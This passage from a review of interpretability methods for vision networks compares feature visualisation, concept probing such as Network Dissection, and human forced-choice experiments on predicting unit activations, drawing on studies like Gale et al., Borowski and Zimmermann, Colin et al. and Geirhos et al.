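| Feature visualisation | Random start | The search on max(5x₁, 4x₂) can end at either feature |
| | Objective | Maximising the whole map repeats the ears of unit 212 across the frame |
| | Regulariser | A generator may draw a whole dog for a unit that responds only to noses |
| | Number of pictures | Several different pictures of unit 143 suggest fur, where one suggested dogs' heads |
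| | Which units to show | The clearest pictures make a whole layer look easy to interpret |
| | Who names the picture | "Cat", "fox" and "fur" all fit the picture of unit 212 |
| Concept probing | Vocabulary | "African chameleon" became "Chinese text" once that concept was available |
| | Labelled images | Unit 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal |
| | Cut-offs | A horse detector became "brown" at a looser threshold |
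| | Keeping only the top label | "Cat" would hide the cars that also activate unit 4e:55 |

Readers can easily overlook the selection of units because they see only the pictures that a paper prints. Forced-choice tasks can measure the effect of this selection by comparing hand-picked units with random ones.

Concept probing moves most of the judgement to an earlier stage. The people who outlined cats for Broden weren't looking at any unit, so they couldn't have drawn the outlines to suit a result they hoped for. The other decisions are also recorded. For example, Bau and colleagues excluded 29 synonyms they considered too general, such as "machine" for "car". Anyone who disagrees with a decision can change it, rerun the program and see which labels change, much as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with the labelled images.

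Someone who looks at a visualisation of fur and labels it "cat" usually leaves no record of the judgement involved. This is partly habit, since researchers could show each picture to several people who don't know what to expect and publish every answer. The Broden dataset does record which concepts people chose to label, but those choices can be bad, and every study that uses Broden has the same omissions.

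### "Crosswalk" or "horizontal lines"

In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained on scenes, Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". It labelled another unit in the same layer with the texture "chequered", while the person labelled it "windows". The person's label was more abstract in the first case and more concrete in the second, so a general human preference for objects can't explain both disagreements.

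Either label for the first unit could be wrong about what the unit responds to, even though both correctly report what happened. "Crosswalk" had the highest IoU of the concepts in Broden, and the person saw horizontal lines in the most active patches.

A unit that responds to any horizontal lines could score highest on "crosswalk". Suppose horizontal lines cover 5% of the pixels and crosswalks cover 0.3%. The unit's mask covers 0.5%, all of it on horizontal lines and 30% of it on crosswalks. Then "horizontal lines" scores 0.5/5 = 0.10, while "crosswalk" scores 0.15/0.65 = 0.23, even though 70% of the mask lies outside crosswalks.

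We could test the two labels by showing the unit a window blind and a crosswalk rotated so that its stripes are vertical. A strong response to the blind and a weak one to the rotated crosswalk would favour "horizontal lines", and the reverse would favour "crosswalk". If the unit responded strongly to both, "stripes" would be a better label than either. Without such a test, we know only that both labels fit the unit's strongest responses.

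### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Suppose a collection has 1,300 photographs of Monarch butterflies, and the 60 photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show Monarchs. The unit's *precision*, the share of these top photographs that belong to one class, is 100%. Its *hit rate*, the share of all Monarch photographs that are among the 60, is only 60/1,300, or 4.6%. The top 60 would be the same even if the other 1,240 Monarch photographs activated the unit less than photographs of teapots do.

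Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real unit much like this. They compared measures of selectivity on 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 photographs the network classified correctly. Unit 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer, had these scores for Monarchs.

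| Measure | How to compute it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating photographs that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | (μ_A − μ_B)/(μ_A + μ_B), where μ_A is the mean activation for Monarchs and μ_B the mean for everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Share of Monarchs above a threshold minus share of other photographs above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
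| Hit rate in the top 60 | Share of all Monarchs that are among those 60 | 0.05 |

Earlier work called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75, and unit 1199 easily exceeds that. But only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch images are among its top 60, and 72 don't activate it at all.

A lower threshold catches most of the Monarchs but also raises many false alarms. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above the threshold that maximises informedness show something else, though their own counts imply slightly under 99%. They call this a false-alarm rate, but the term usually means the share of *other photographs* that are above the threshold, which can't exceed 18% here because the informedness is 0.82. If the threshold catches 94% of the Monarchs and 12% of the rest, for example, about 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other photographs are above it. With the same rates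 in a collection that was half Monarchs, 89% of the photographs above the threshold would show Monarchs.

So the 99% depends on how rare Monarchs are as well as on the unit. Still, AlexNet classifies images from 1,000 classes, and among those images, an activation above this threshold only raises the chance of a Monarch from 0.17% to about 1.3%.

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) is also misleading, because most photographs don't activate unit 1199 at all. The mean for all other photographs is then close to zero, so a class needs only a moderately higher mean to get a high score. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the class with the most photographs among its strongest responses was "orangutan". About two thirds of the units tested in fc7 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The correlation between the two measures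 was 0.38.

Gale and colleagues also looked for units that respond more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of another class, but found none. The closest was a unit in fc7, which responded more strongly to 8% of the Monarch images than to any image of another class.

They then examined 49 units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Their test set had 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, including 300 of buses. Nearly all the bus photographs activated these units, on average more strongly than other photographs did. But for every unit, buses made up less than 60% of the 100 photographs that activated it most. For the unit with the highest bus IoU in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none of those 100 photographs were of buses.

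Gale and colleagues conclude from these results that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They acknowledge that this partly depends on how "object detector" is defined. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. This test could be slightly too harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so detecting a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false alarm. The test also covers only object classes. A unit that perfectly detected rows of windows would fail as a bus detector, because trains have them too. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes. Their results are strong evidence against the label "Monarch detector", but they don't show that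 the unit has no describable meaning.

### What viewers made of the pictures

In the same study, people judged feature visualisations of 3,299 AlexNet units. Gale and colleagues used a generator network to make 100 pictures for each unit and showed them in a grid. Five or six people viewed each grid, said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did. The last three rows of the table cover only the units for which at least 80% of viewers said yes.

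| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Viewers' names agree with each other | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Name matches the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Name matches the class with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The output layer is a useful check because each unit's class is known. When viewers agreed that a picture showed an object, they nearly always named the class correctly, so the pictures can show what a unit represents. For hidden units, viewers mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the measures. All the viewers of one conv5 unit saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". The figures for conv5 are rough, since 4.3% of its 256 units is only 11.

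The wording of the question probably lowered the numbers for hidden units. Viewers had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a clear picture of fur would count as a failure. Bau and colleagues' raters had accepted a human description for 76% of the conv5 units in their AlexNet. That network had learned scenes instead of objects, and the raters saw photographs, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But Bau's raters could also accept any phrase as a description, including "horizontal lines", and this alone could explain much of the gap between 76% and 4.3%.

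The researchers also used judgement when they compared the answers. They counted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as agreement, which seems fair. For another unit, they put "green peppers" and "apples" in the same broad class, which is more debatable. A stricter reader would have found less agreement in the same answers.

### Why examples don't settle a concept

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) gives a philosophical reason why such disagreements are hard to resolve. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes being an animal and usually having fur and four legs. Both families of methods define or recognise a concept from a set of instances, which is only part of its extension, and many meanings fit the same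 instances. Sixty photographs of Monarchs also fit "orange wings with black veins" and, if the butterflies are all on plants, "something orange on a leaf".

Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to Network Dissection. The best explanation on a limited list may still be false because the true one isn't on the list. Letting people look at the active regions removes the list, but it raises W. V. O. Quine's problem of the indeterminacy of reference. One image region can have several meanings, so the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an airplane. Feature visualisations have the same problem because somebody has to name them. They also have a version of the bad lot problem if the search gets stuck at a picture that is only better than similar ones.

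The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Quine's point was about human language, and people manage to communicate anyway. A well-chosen set of examples can rule out the alternatives that matter, even though it can't rule out all of them. For instance, a viceroy butterfly, a different species with very similar wings, would help to separate "Monarch" from the wing pattern. Räz grants that TCAV partly overcomes the problem because users can choose as many examples as they like.

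Räz also recommends combining methods, because agreement between independent methods is better evidence than a result from one alone. He considers TCAV and feature visualisation independent because only feature visualisation searches for the best image. They are less independent if the person who names the picture already knows which concept TCAV tested. Network Dissection and feature visualisation also share a limitation, since both describe only a unit's strong responses. Räz also proposes using artificial images labelled with intermediate concepts as well as classes, which would at least show whether a method finds concepts that are known to matter.

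Räz also claims, more favourably, that networks learn relations between concepts that nobody taught them. Bau and colleagues found airplane units in a network trained only to recognise scenes, where airplanes help to identify both airfields and hangars. Räz takes this as evidence that the network has learned something about meaning, beyond lists of instances. But the evidence comes from the same methods that he calls unreliable, so the network might have linked hangars to shiny tubes rather than to airplanes. The weaker claim that training on scenes produced an unlabelled feature useful for several classes would still hold. Freiesleben goes too far when he presents Räz as finding the evidence for concepts in single units compelling.

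### Testing hypotheses and finding them

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised interpretability researchers for building intuitions instead of stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Freiesleben agrees, and blames vague claims that a network "represents" a concept, which he thinks leave readers with anecdotes. For example, the top 60 photographs for unit 1199 suggest that it is a Monarch detector, but looking at them for longer would never refute that idea. The idea became testable only when Gale and colleagues asked how many Monarchs the unit missed and what else activated it.

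*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal methods come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but rates those methods' hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that findings need testing against explicit alternatives, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

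In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn make a case for open-ended observation. They argue that a mature science can use a single number to choose between a few well-understood hypotheses, but that interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. Somebody had to see cells under a microscope before anyone could count them. They also warn that a carefully measured number is useless if it doesn't track the property of interest. In their own work, summary statistics made a training method look promising until they inspected the features. CCMAS had the same problem, since a score of 0.92 turned out to mean little once every photograph's activation was plotted.

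Olah and Jermyn admit that people can very easily fool themselves this way. Their main safeguard is to trust a pattern if it is too complex to be noise and could only have come from the network. By this standard, a legible picture made with a weak regulariser is good evidence that the network contains some such structure. A picture from a generator or a diffusion model is much weaker evidence, because the prior could have supplied the structure. The safeguard also does not establish whether "cat" or "fox" is the right name.

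The two positions are compatible if researchers treat the name they give a picture as a hypothesis and test it on images they did not use to form it. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* does this for units that respond to colour. It requires an interpretation to be complete, falsifiable and relevant, and tests it with artificial images, photographs, changes to the input and ablation. Only five units in a ResNet50 and two vision transformers met all three criteria. Colour is also a favourable case, because one can change the colour of an image and leave everything else as it was, whereas it would be much harder to remove the Monarch from a photograph and keep the orange wings.

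## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's response

A person can test an interpretation of unit 212 by using it to predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more, without having to choose between "cat" and "fox". Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They describe their study as the first to measure how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. Most later studies use the same task or a variation of it.

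### How the forced-choice task works

A trial for unit 212 would go as follows.

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly. These are either feature visualisations or natural exemplars. On the other side are nine images of the same kind that activate it as little as possible.
2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other activates it very weakly.
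3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly, and gives a confidence level from 1 to 3.
4. The program shows the right answer and moves on to another unit.

The network's activations determine which answer is right, so nobody has to judge whether "beer" and "glass" agree. The score is the percentage of right answers, and guessing gives 50%. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 60% of trials, not 80%.

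The task is also lenient, because people can answer correctly with a wrong description of the unit. If the query images show a cat and a bus, then "cat", "fox", "fur" and "animal" all lead to the right answer. A high score means that people can tell very strong responses from very weak ones. Borowski and colleagues made the task easy on purpose, to get an upper bound on how much the pictures can help. The strongly activating query image was always among the top 110 of 50,000 photographs.

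### Synthetic images against photographs

Their first experiment tested 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw feature visualisations made with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, natural exemplars, or no references. Without references, they scored close to 50%. With feature visualisations they scored 82%, so these images do contain useful information. But natural exemplars, which the researchers had intended as a baseline, raised the score to 92%. Participants were also more confident with natural exemplars and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

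A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of references. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) then repeated the comparison online with 260 people.

| Experiment | References | Synthetic images | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
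| Second, in the laboratory | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, in the laboratory | One strong | 64% (65% in the abstract) | 73% |
| Online repeat | Nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images in every experiment, and their scores with photographs also varied less. With nine strong and nine weak references, the score for synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82%. The experiments used different channels and participants, so the often-quoted 82% is better read as the top of a range.

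One could object that natural exemplars have an unfair advantage because the query images are photographs too. A participant might match one photograph of a terrier to nine others without knowing what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images, and that researchers had promoted synthetic images as a more precise guide to what a unit detects. Their reply is convincing if the goal is to predict responses to photographs. However, the result doesn't show that the synthetic images misrepresent the unit. They could be accurate but hard to use, and a few participants described them as exhausting to understand.

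Experience with neural networks made no significant difference in the second experiment, which had 10 experts and 13 non-experts. This result helped later researchers, who could recruit large numbers of people online.

The first experiment also addressed the worry that papers print only the clearest pictures. Nine of its 45 channels were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and the rest were random. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't significant for either kind of reference. This is mildly reassuring, but with nine hand-picked channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

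### Testing whether synthetic images isolate causes

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate the cause of a unit's response, such as a tennis ball, from things that merely occur with it, such as a dog. Someone who has seen a synthetic image of the ball alone should be able to predict that covering the ball in a photograph will lower the unit's activation a lot, while covering the dog will hardly change it.

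Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 18 channels of InceptionV1. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, with a square covering 16% of the picture. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating references, without any weak ones, and picked the copy with the higher activation. Both copies came from the same photograph, so participants could not choose between them by matching the photograph's subject to the references.

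The study involved 323 people recruited online. The analysis included 50 people in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed attention checks.

| References | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| Nine natural exemplars; five exemplars and four synthetic images; or nine exemplars blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

People predicted better with any kind of reference image than with none, but the kinds did not differ significantly. If synthetic images isolated the causes of a unit's response much better than photographs do, they should have produced a clearly higher score. Mixing the two kinds was no better than using one, although researchers often look at them together.

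The gain over having no references was also small. Participants got 60% of the trials right without references and 67% with synthetic images. Much of the 60% probably came from common sense, because always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would have scored about 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which it covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky.

However, the task may have been too insensitive to detect a real advantage for synthetic images. Even the blurred exemplars, which leave only the most activating patch sharp and so nearly show participants where to look, didn't raise the score above 67%. The two first authors, who had designed the test, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The two squares could overlap, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. Scores tended to be higher when the activations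 differed more. The study is therefore good evidence against a large causal advantage, but it can't rule out a small one.

People who saw synthetic images agreed with each other less often about individual trials than people who saw ordinary photographs, so explanations based on synthetic images may be less repeatable. The researchers suggest that viewers pick up more consistent information from familiar images.

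### Nine networks

All of these results come from InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had developed the visualisation recipe. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original forced-choice task to nine networks, chosen to vary in size (from 6.8 million weights in GoogLeNet to 89 million in ConvNeXt-B), architecture, training data and training method. The study tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks. About 30 people did the task for each unit.

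With natural exemplars, people scored around 80% on every network. Larger networks were no easier to interpret, and neither were networks trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored slightly lower on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. A larger network has more units, so it could in principle give each feature its own unit and avoid superposition, but the experiment suggests that training doesn't lead to this. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, which they considered the smallest of practical interest, so scale may still have smaller effects.

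Natural exemplars helped people predict a unit's response better than synthetic images did in all seven networks where people saw both. The researchers tested the two vision transformers only with natural exemplars because they didn't trust the available method of making synthetic images for transformers. That method produced legible images only because it added large amounts of noise, which the researchers considered close to a random search for activating images.

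For the other networks, they tuned the synthetic pictures separately for each unit, increasing the weight of the diversity term as far as they could while the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. This makes the result more informative than a comparison with badly tuned pictures. The synthetic pictures activated the units more than the exemplars did but helped people less, so strong activation alone doesn't make a picture a good explanation.

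The synthetic images also became less helpful as the networks became more accurate. This could mean that the units of accurate networks are harder to understand, but the recipe for generating the images is also a plausible cause. Fel and colleagues had found that the recipe fails on modern networks, and tuning two of its settings wouldn't necessarily fix that. Scores for natural exemplars, which don't depend on a recipe, did not decline as accuracy rose.

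Training a network to resist adversarial examples did help. The study included three versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained this way. People did significantly better with synthetic images of its units than with those of any other network except GoogLeNet. This is probably because small, static-like changes have less effect on such a network's activations, so the search has less reason to add them. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful for this network.

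When people saw photographs, their confident answers were right more often than their less confident ones in almost all networks. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two networks.

### Less extreme query images

The 80% score comes from query images at the far ends of a unit's activation range, so it may overstate how well people understand the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with less extreme photographs on two of the three versions of ResNet-50, the standard one and one trained on 400 million images. They kept the same reference images and drew the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

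A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do, so in a collection of 1.28 million images, about 12,800 activate it more strongly. Replacing the most extreme query images with ones at this percentile is a small change, but it lowered scores sharply with natural exemplars and brought them close to chance with synthetic images. With exemplars, scores fell further at the 95th percentile and again at the 85th. The units that were easiest with extreme query images were not always easy with less extreme ones.

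The researchers considered whether the harder version was unfair. It would be if a unit had separate groups of very strong and weaker responses, because the references would illustrate only the first group while the questions were about the second. They found that activations had a single peak and tailed off smoothly, and concluded that all the query images belonged to the same kind of behaviour. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose a unit responds to cats at up to its full strength and to shaggy carpets at up to 60% of it. Activations would vary a lot within each kind of photograph, so the two ranges could merge into one smooth curve. The references would then show only cats, and people couldn't learn from them that the unit also responds to carpets.

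The harder version is a fair test of the explanations, even if it may be unfair to the participants, because nearly all the photographs a network processes produce responses between the extremes. The fur picture of unit 212 could help someone score 90% on the easy task while giving them almost no information about how the unit responds to an ordinary image.

### Answering by elimination

The weakly activating references create a different problem. If they mostly show monkeys and one of the two query images also shows a monkey, participants can correctly pick the other image without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues noticed such trials when they compared units to learned directions.

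In a later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps people. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

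So the task's real baseline is above 50% and depends on the network. In the study of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, they find that ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50's baseline leaves 40 points to gain, and people gained 23 of them, or 57.5%. The transformer's baseline leaves 46.4 points, and people gained 26.4, or 56.9%, so the two networks are about equal by this measure. Under either correction, ResNet-50's original three-point lead is not evidence that its units are easier to interpret.

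Elimination could also account for some of the advantage of natural exemplars. Borowski and colleagues used photographs as weak references in one condition and synthetic images in the other, and a category such as monkeys is much easier to rule out from photographs. When participants saw one strong reference and no weak ones, the advantage of photographs was 9 points instead of 19, though the change in the number of strong references may explain part of the difference. In the task with covered squares, where there were no weak references and both query images came from one photograph, the advantage disappeared. Natural exemplars probably work better partly because they help people match and rule out whole categories of image. Elimination can't be the only reason, because photographs still had an advantage when there were no weak references and only one strong one.

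### Units against learned directions

Colin and colleagues compared units with learned directions in three experiments, all using the forced-choice task with photographs as references. They tested 80 units in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16 and paired each unit with a direction from the same layer. Each participant answered 40 questions, either about units or about directions. Each unit and each direction had ten different trials.

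Their first experiment used the ordinary task. For the second, they looked for weak references from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, so that participants had to find a visual pattern instead of excluding a category. If the strong references showed dogs, for example, the weak ones should too. When there weren't enough matching images, they moved up to a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The third experiment applied this control to VGG16.

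| Experiment | Units | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

Learned directions were significantly easier in all three experiments. In ResNet50, their advantage almost doubled when participants could rely less on categories, as would be expected if elimination had raised the scores for units that respond to a confusing mixture of things. Colin and colleagues reviewed the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked, so the scores may still be somewhat too high.

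The scores for learned directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38, so these directions help most in the later layers. The correlations for units were weaker and not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to interpret when people were tested on units, but ResNet50 did better on learned directions. Colin and colleagues explain this by how the networks spread features over units. They measured how close each learned direction was to a single unit, on a scale from 0 (involves all units equally) to 1 (coincides with one unit). The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's features are somewhat more spread out, and testing its units one by one underestimates how clear those features are.

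This is a good reason to be careful with the result for nine networks, which also came from single units. A large network could contain clearer features than a small one and still get the same score if it spread them over more units. But two networks are too few to show that a difference of 0.05 in this measure was the cause.

### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with two tasks in which participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. Colin and colleagues applied them to directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from six vision transformers. For each direction, participants saw a feature visualisation made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and a heat map for each exemplar showing where the direction was active.

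In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active. Each click was scored against a heat map of the direction's activity in that photograph, with 50 for a spot of average activity and 100 for the most active spot. In the second task, participants described the direction in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language model then measured how similar different participants' descriptions of the same direction were.

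The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses. The table gives the typical score for each network.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
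| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size but learned only to classify labelled images. This agrees with the earlier finding that newer networks aren't easier to interpret. The experiment also avoids two weaknesses of that finding, because it uses learned directions instead of units and the answer can't be found by elimination.

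The clicking score depends on the heat maps, which are estimates made by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the activation changes. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, the order of the networks stayed broadly the same.

Their claim that interpretability is unrelated to a network's ability is less secure. None of the correlations between the two was significant, but interpretability scores had correlations of between −0.54 and −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions, a standard test of vision models. Correlations of that size could easily reflect a real trade-off that six networks, the number tested, are too few to confirm. The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a direction's activity was within the image. That makes sense, because it is much easier to guess what matters about one small patch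 than about activity spread over a whole scene.

Participants were more confident about DINOv2's directions than about those of any other network, yet DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the least similar descriptions. This shows that people can find a set of pictures clear and still be wrong about what the network responds to.

### Newer pictures and concept labels

The same warning applies to studies of newer visualisation methods, which often ask people how clear the pictures are. Fifty-eight participants preferred the pictures from Görgün and colleagues, and four people rated EnergyDPS. Their judgements show that these methods produce clearer images, but not whether clearer images help anyone predict a unit's response. The history of synthetic images gives some reason to doubt that they do.

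*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether MACO helps people predict a unit's response, using the task with covered squares. The 174 participants saw pictures from one of several visualisation methods, or no pictures, and the choice of method significantly affected how often they picked the right copy. This is better evidence for MACO than ratings of clarity would be. However, all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "fire engine". A viewer who recognises the class can work out which square hides the fire engine from ordinary knowledge of fire engines. Viewers can't do this with hidden units, which are the ones that people need explained. The experiment also didn't compare the visualisation methods with natural exemplars, so it doesn't show whether MACO would have helped people more than a few photographs.

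None of these experiments tested concept probing by giving participants a concept label or a probing score instead of pictures. Borowski and colleagues and both studies led by Zimmermann compared kinds of picture, and Colin and colleagues compared units with learned directions, showing the same kind of picture for each. The experiments therefore don't show whether a label and score such as "cat, IoU 0.12" would help someone predict unit 212's response better or worse than nine photographs would. The raters who judged Network Dissection's labels decided whether a phrase described images they could already see, which is easier than predicting a unit's response to a new image.

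The forced-choice task could make the comparison with little change. One group would see nine exemplars, a second would see a feature visualisation and a third would see only the label, and all three would answer the same questions. The results would depend heavily on the query images. A label such as "cat" should help people choose between a cat and a bus, but not between two cats. Most pairs of photographs also wouldn't show whether "crosswalk" or "horizontal lines" is the better label, so the experiment would need deliberately chosen pairs, such as the window blind and the rotated crosswalk.

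## Whether a maximal image shows how natural images are processed

Photographs help people predict a unit's responses better than feature visualisations do, possibly because a synthetic image activates the unit by a route that photographs hardly use. That would undermine a central claim for these synthetic images, which *Feature Visualization* introduces as a way to see how GoogLeNet "builds up its understanding of images over many layers". In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on the same network, under the name InceptionV1. They also proved how little one can conclude about an unknown unit from its highest and lowest activations alone.

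### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate many of the same units throughout the network. If a feature visualisation made for the "tabby cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those units too. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a sanity check that a sound method should pass. They used the units of the output layer because each represents a known class.

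For one layer, the check works as follows.

1. Run pairs of photographs of the same class through the network, and measure how similar their activations are in that layer.
2. Do the same for pairs of photographs of different classes.
3. Do the same for pairs made up of a class's feature visualisation and a photograph of that class.
4. Rescale the third similarity so that the value for different classes becomes 0 and the value for the same class becomes 1:

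normalised score = (s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations in each of two sets by size and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the similarity averages 0.5 for two photographs of cats, 0.3 for a photograph of a cat and one of a bus, and 0.32 for the cat visualisation and a photograph of a cat. The normalised score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The score is low, even though 0.32 is more than half of 0.5, because the visualisation is only slightly more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a bus is.

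InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing all the validation photographs of different classes in each would have taken about 1,800 years. Geirhos and colleagues therefore drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each class, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The normalised score was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a class's visualisation was about as similar to photographs of the class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The score rose in the last third, which isn't surprising because the search maximises an output of the final layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

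A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed only because they look different from the photographs in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons on ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but somewhat different photographs, and on NINCO, which contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the kind of image therefore can't explain the result. However, both photographs in each of these pairs come from the same collection, while the original check pairs two different kinds of image. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been a closer control.

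The layout of the pictures may also lower the score. The correlation covers every channel at every position, or 802,816 values in the largest layer. Photographs usually show one animal near the middle, so a picture with ears in seven places could activate the right channels and still score badly. Averaging each channel over its map before computing the correlation would show how much layout matters.

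Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broad for a test of one network, one visualisation method and ten output units, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The check also provides little evidence about hidden units, though it could be adapted to them by using the photographs that most activate a hidden unit in place of those from a class. Still, the score was near zero across two thirds of the network, which is a poor result for pictures that are supposed to show how the network builds up its representation of an image.

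Passing the check would prove less than failing it does. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, because it would activate the same units as the photographs. Viewers would then wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs.

### Newer methods

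Even a perfect image prior would not make the single best image typical. If colour images had 150,528 values that varied independently around mid-grey, each with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image would be plain grey. But almost every randomly drawn image would lie at a distance of about √150,528 ≈ 388 from plain grey. A search for the most probable image would therefore return one that looks like none of the others. Zhou and colleagues list this mismatch among the biases of activation maximisation, which their method avoids by sampling.

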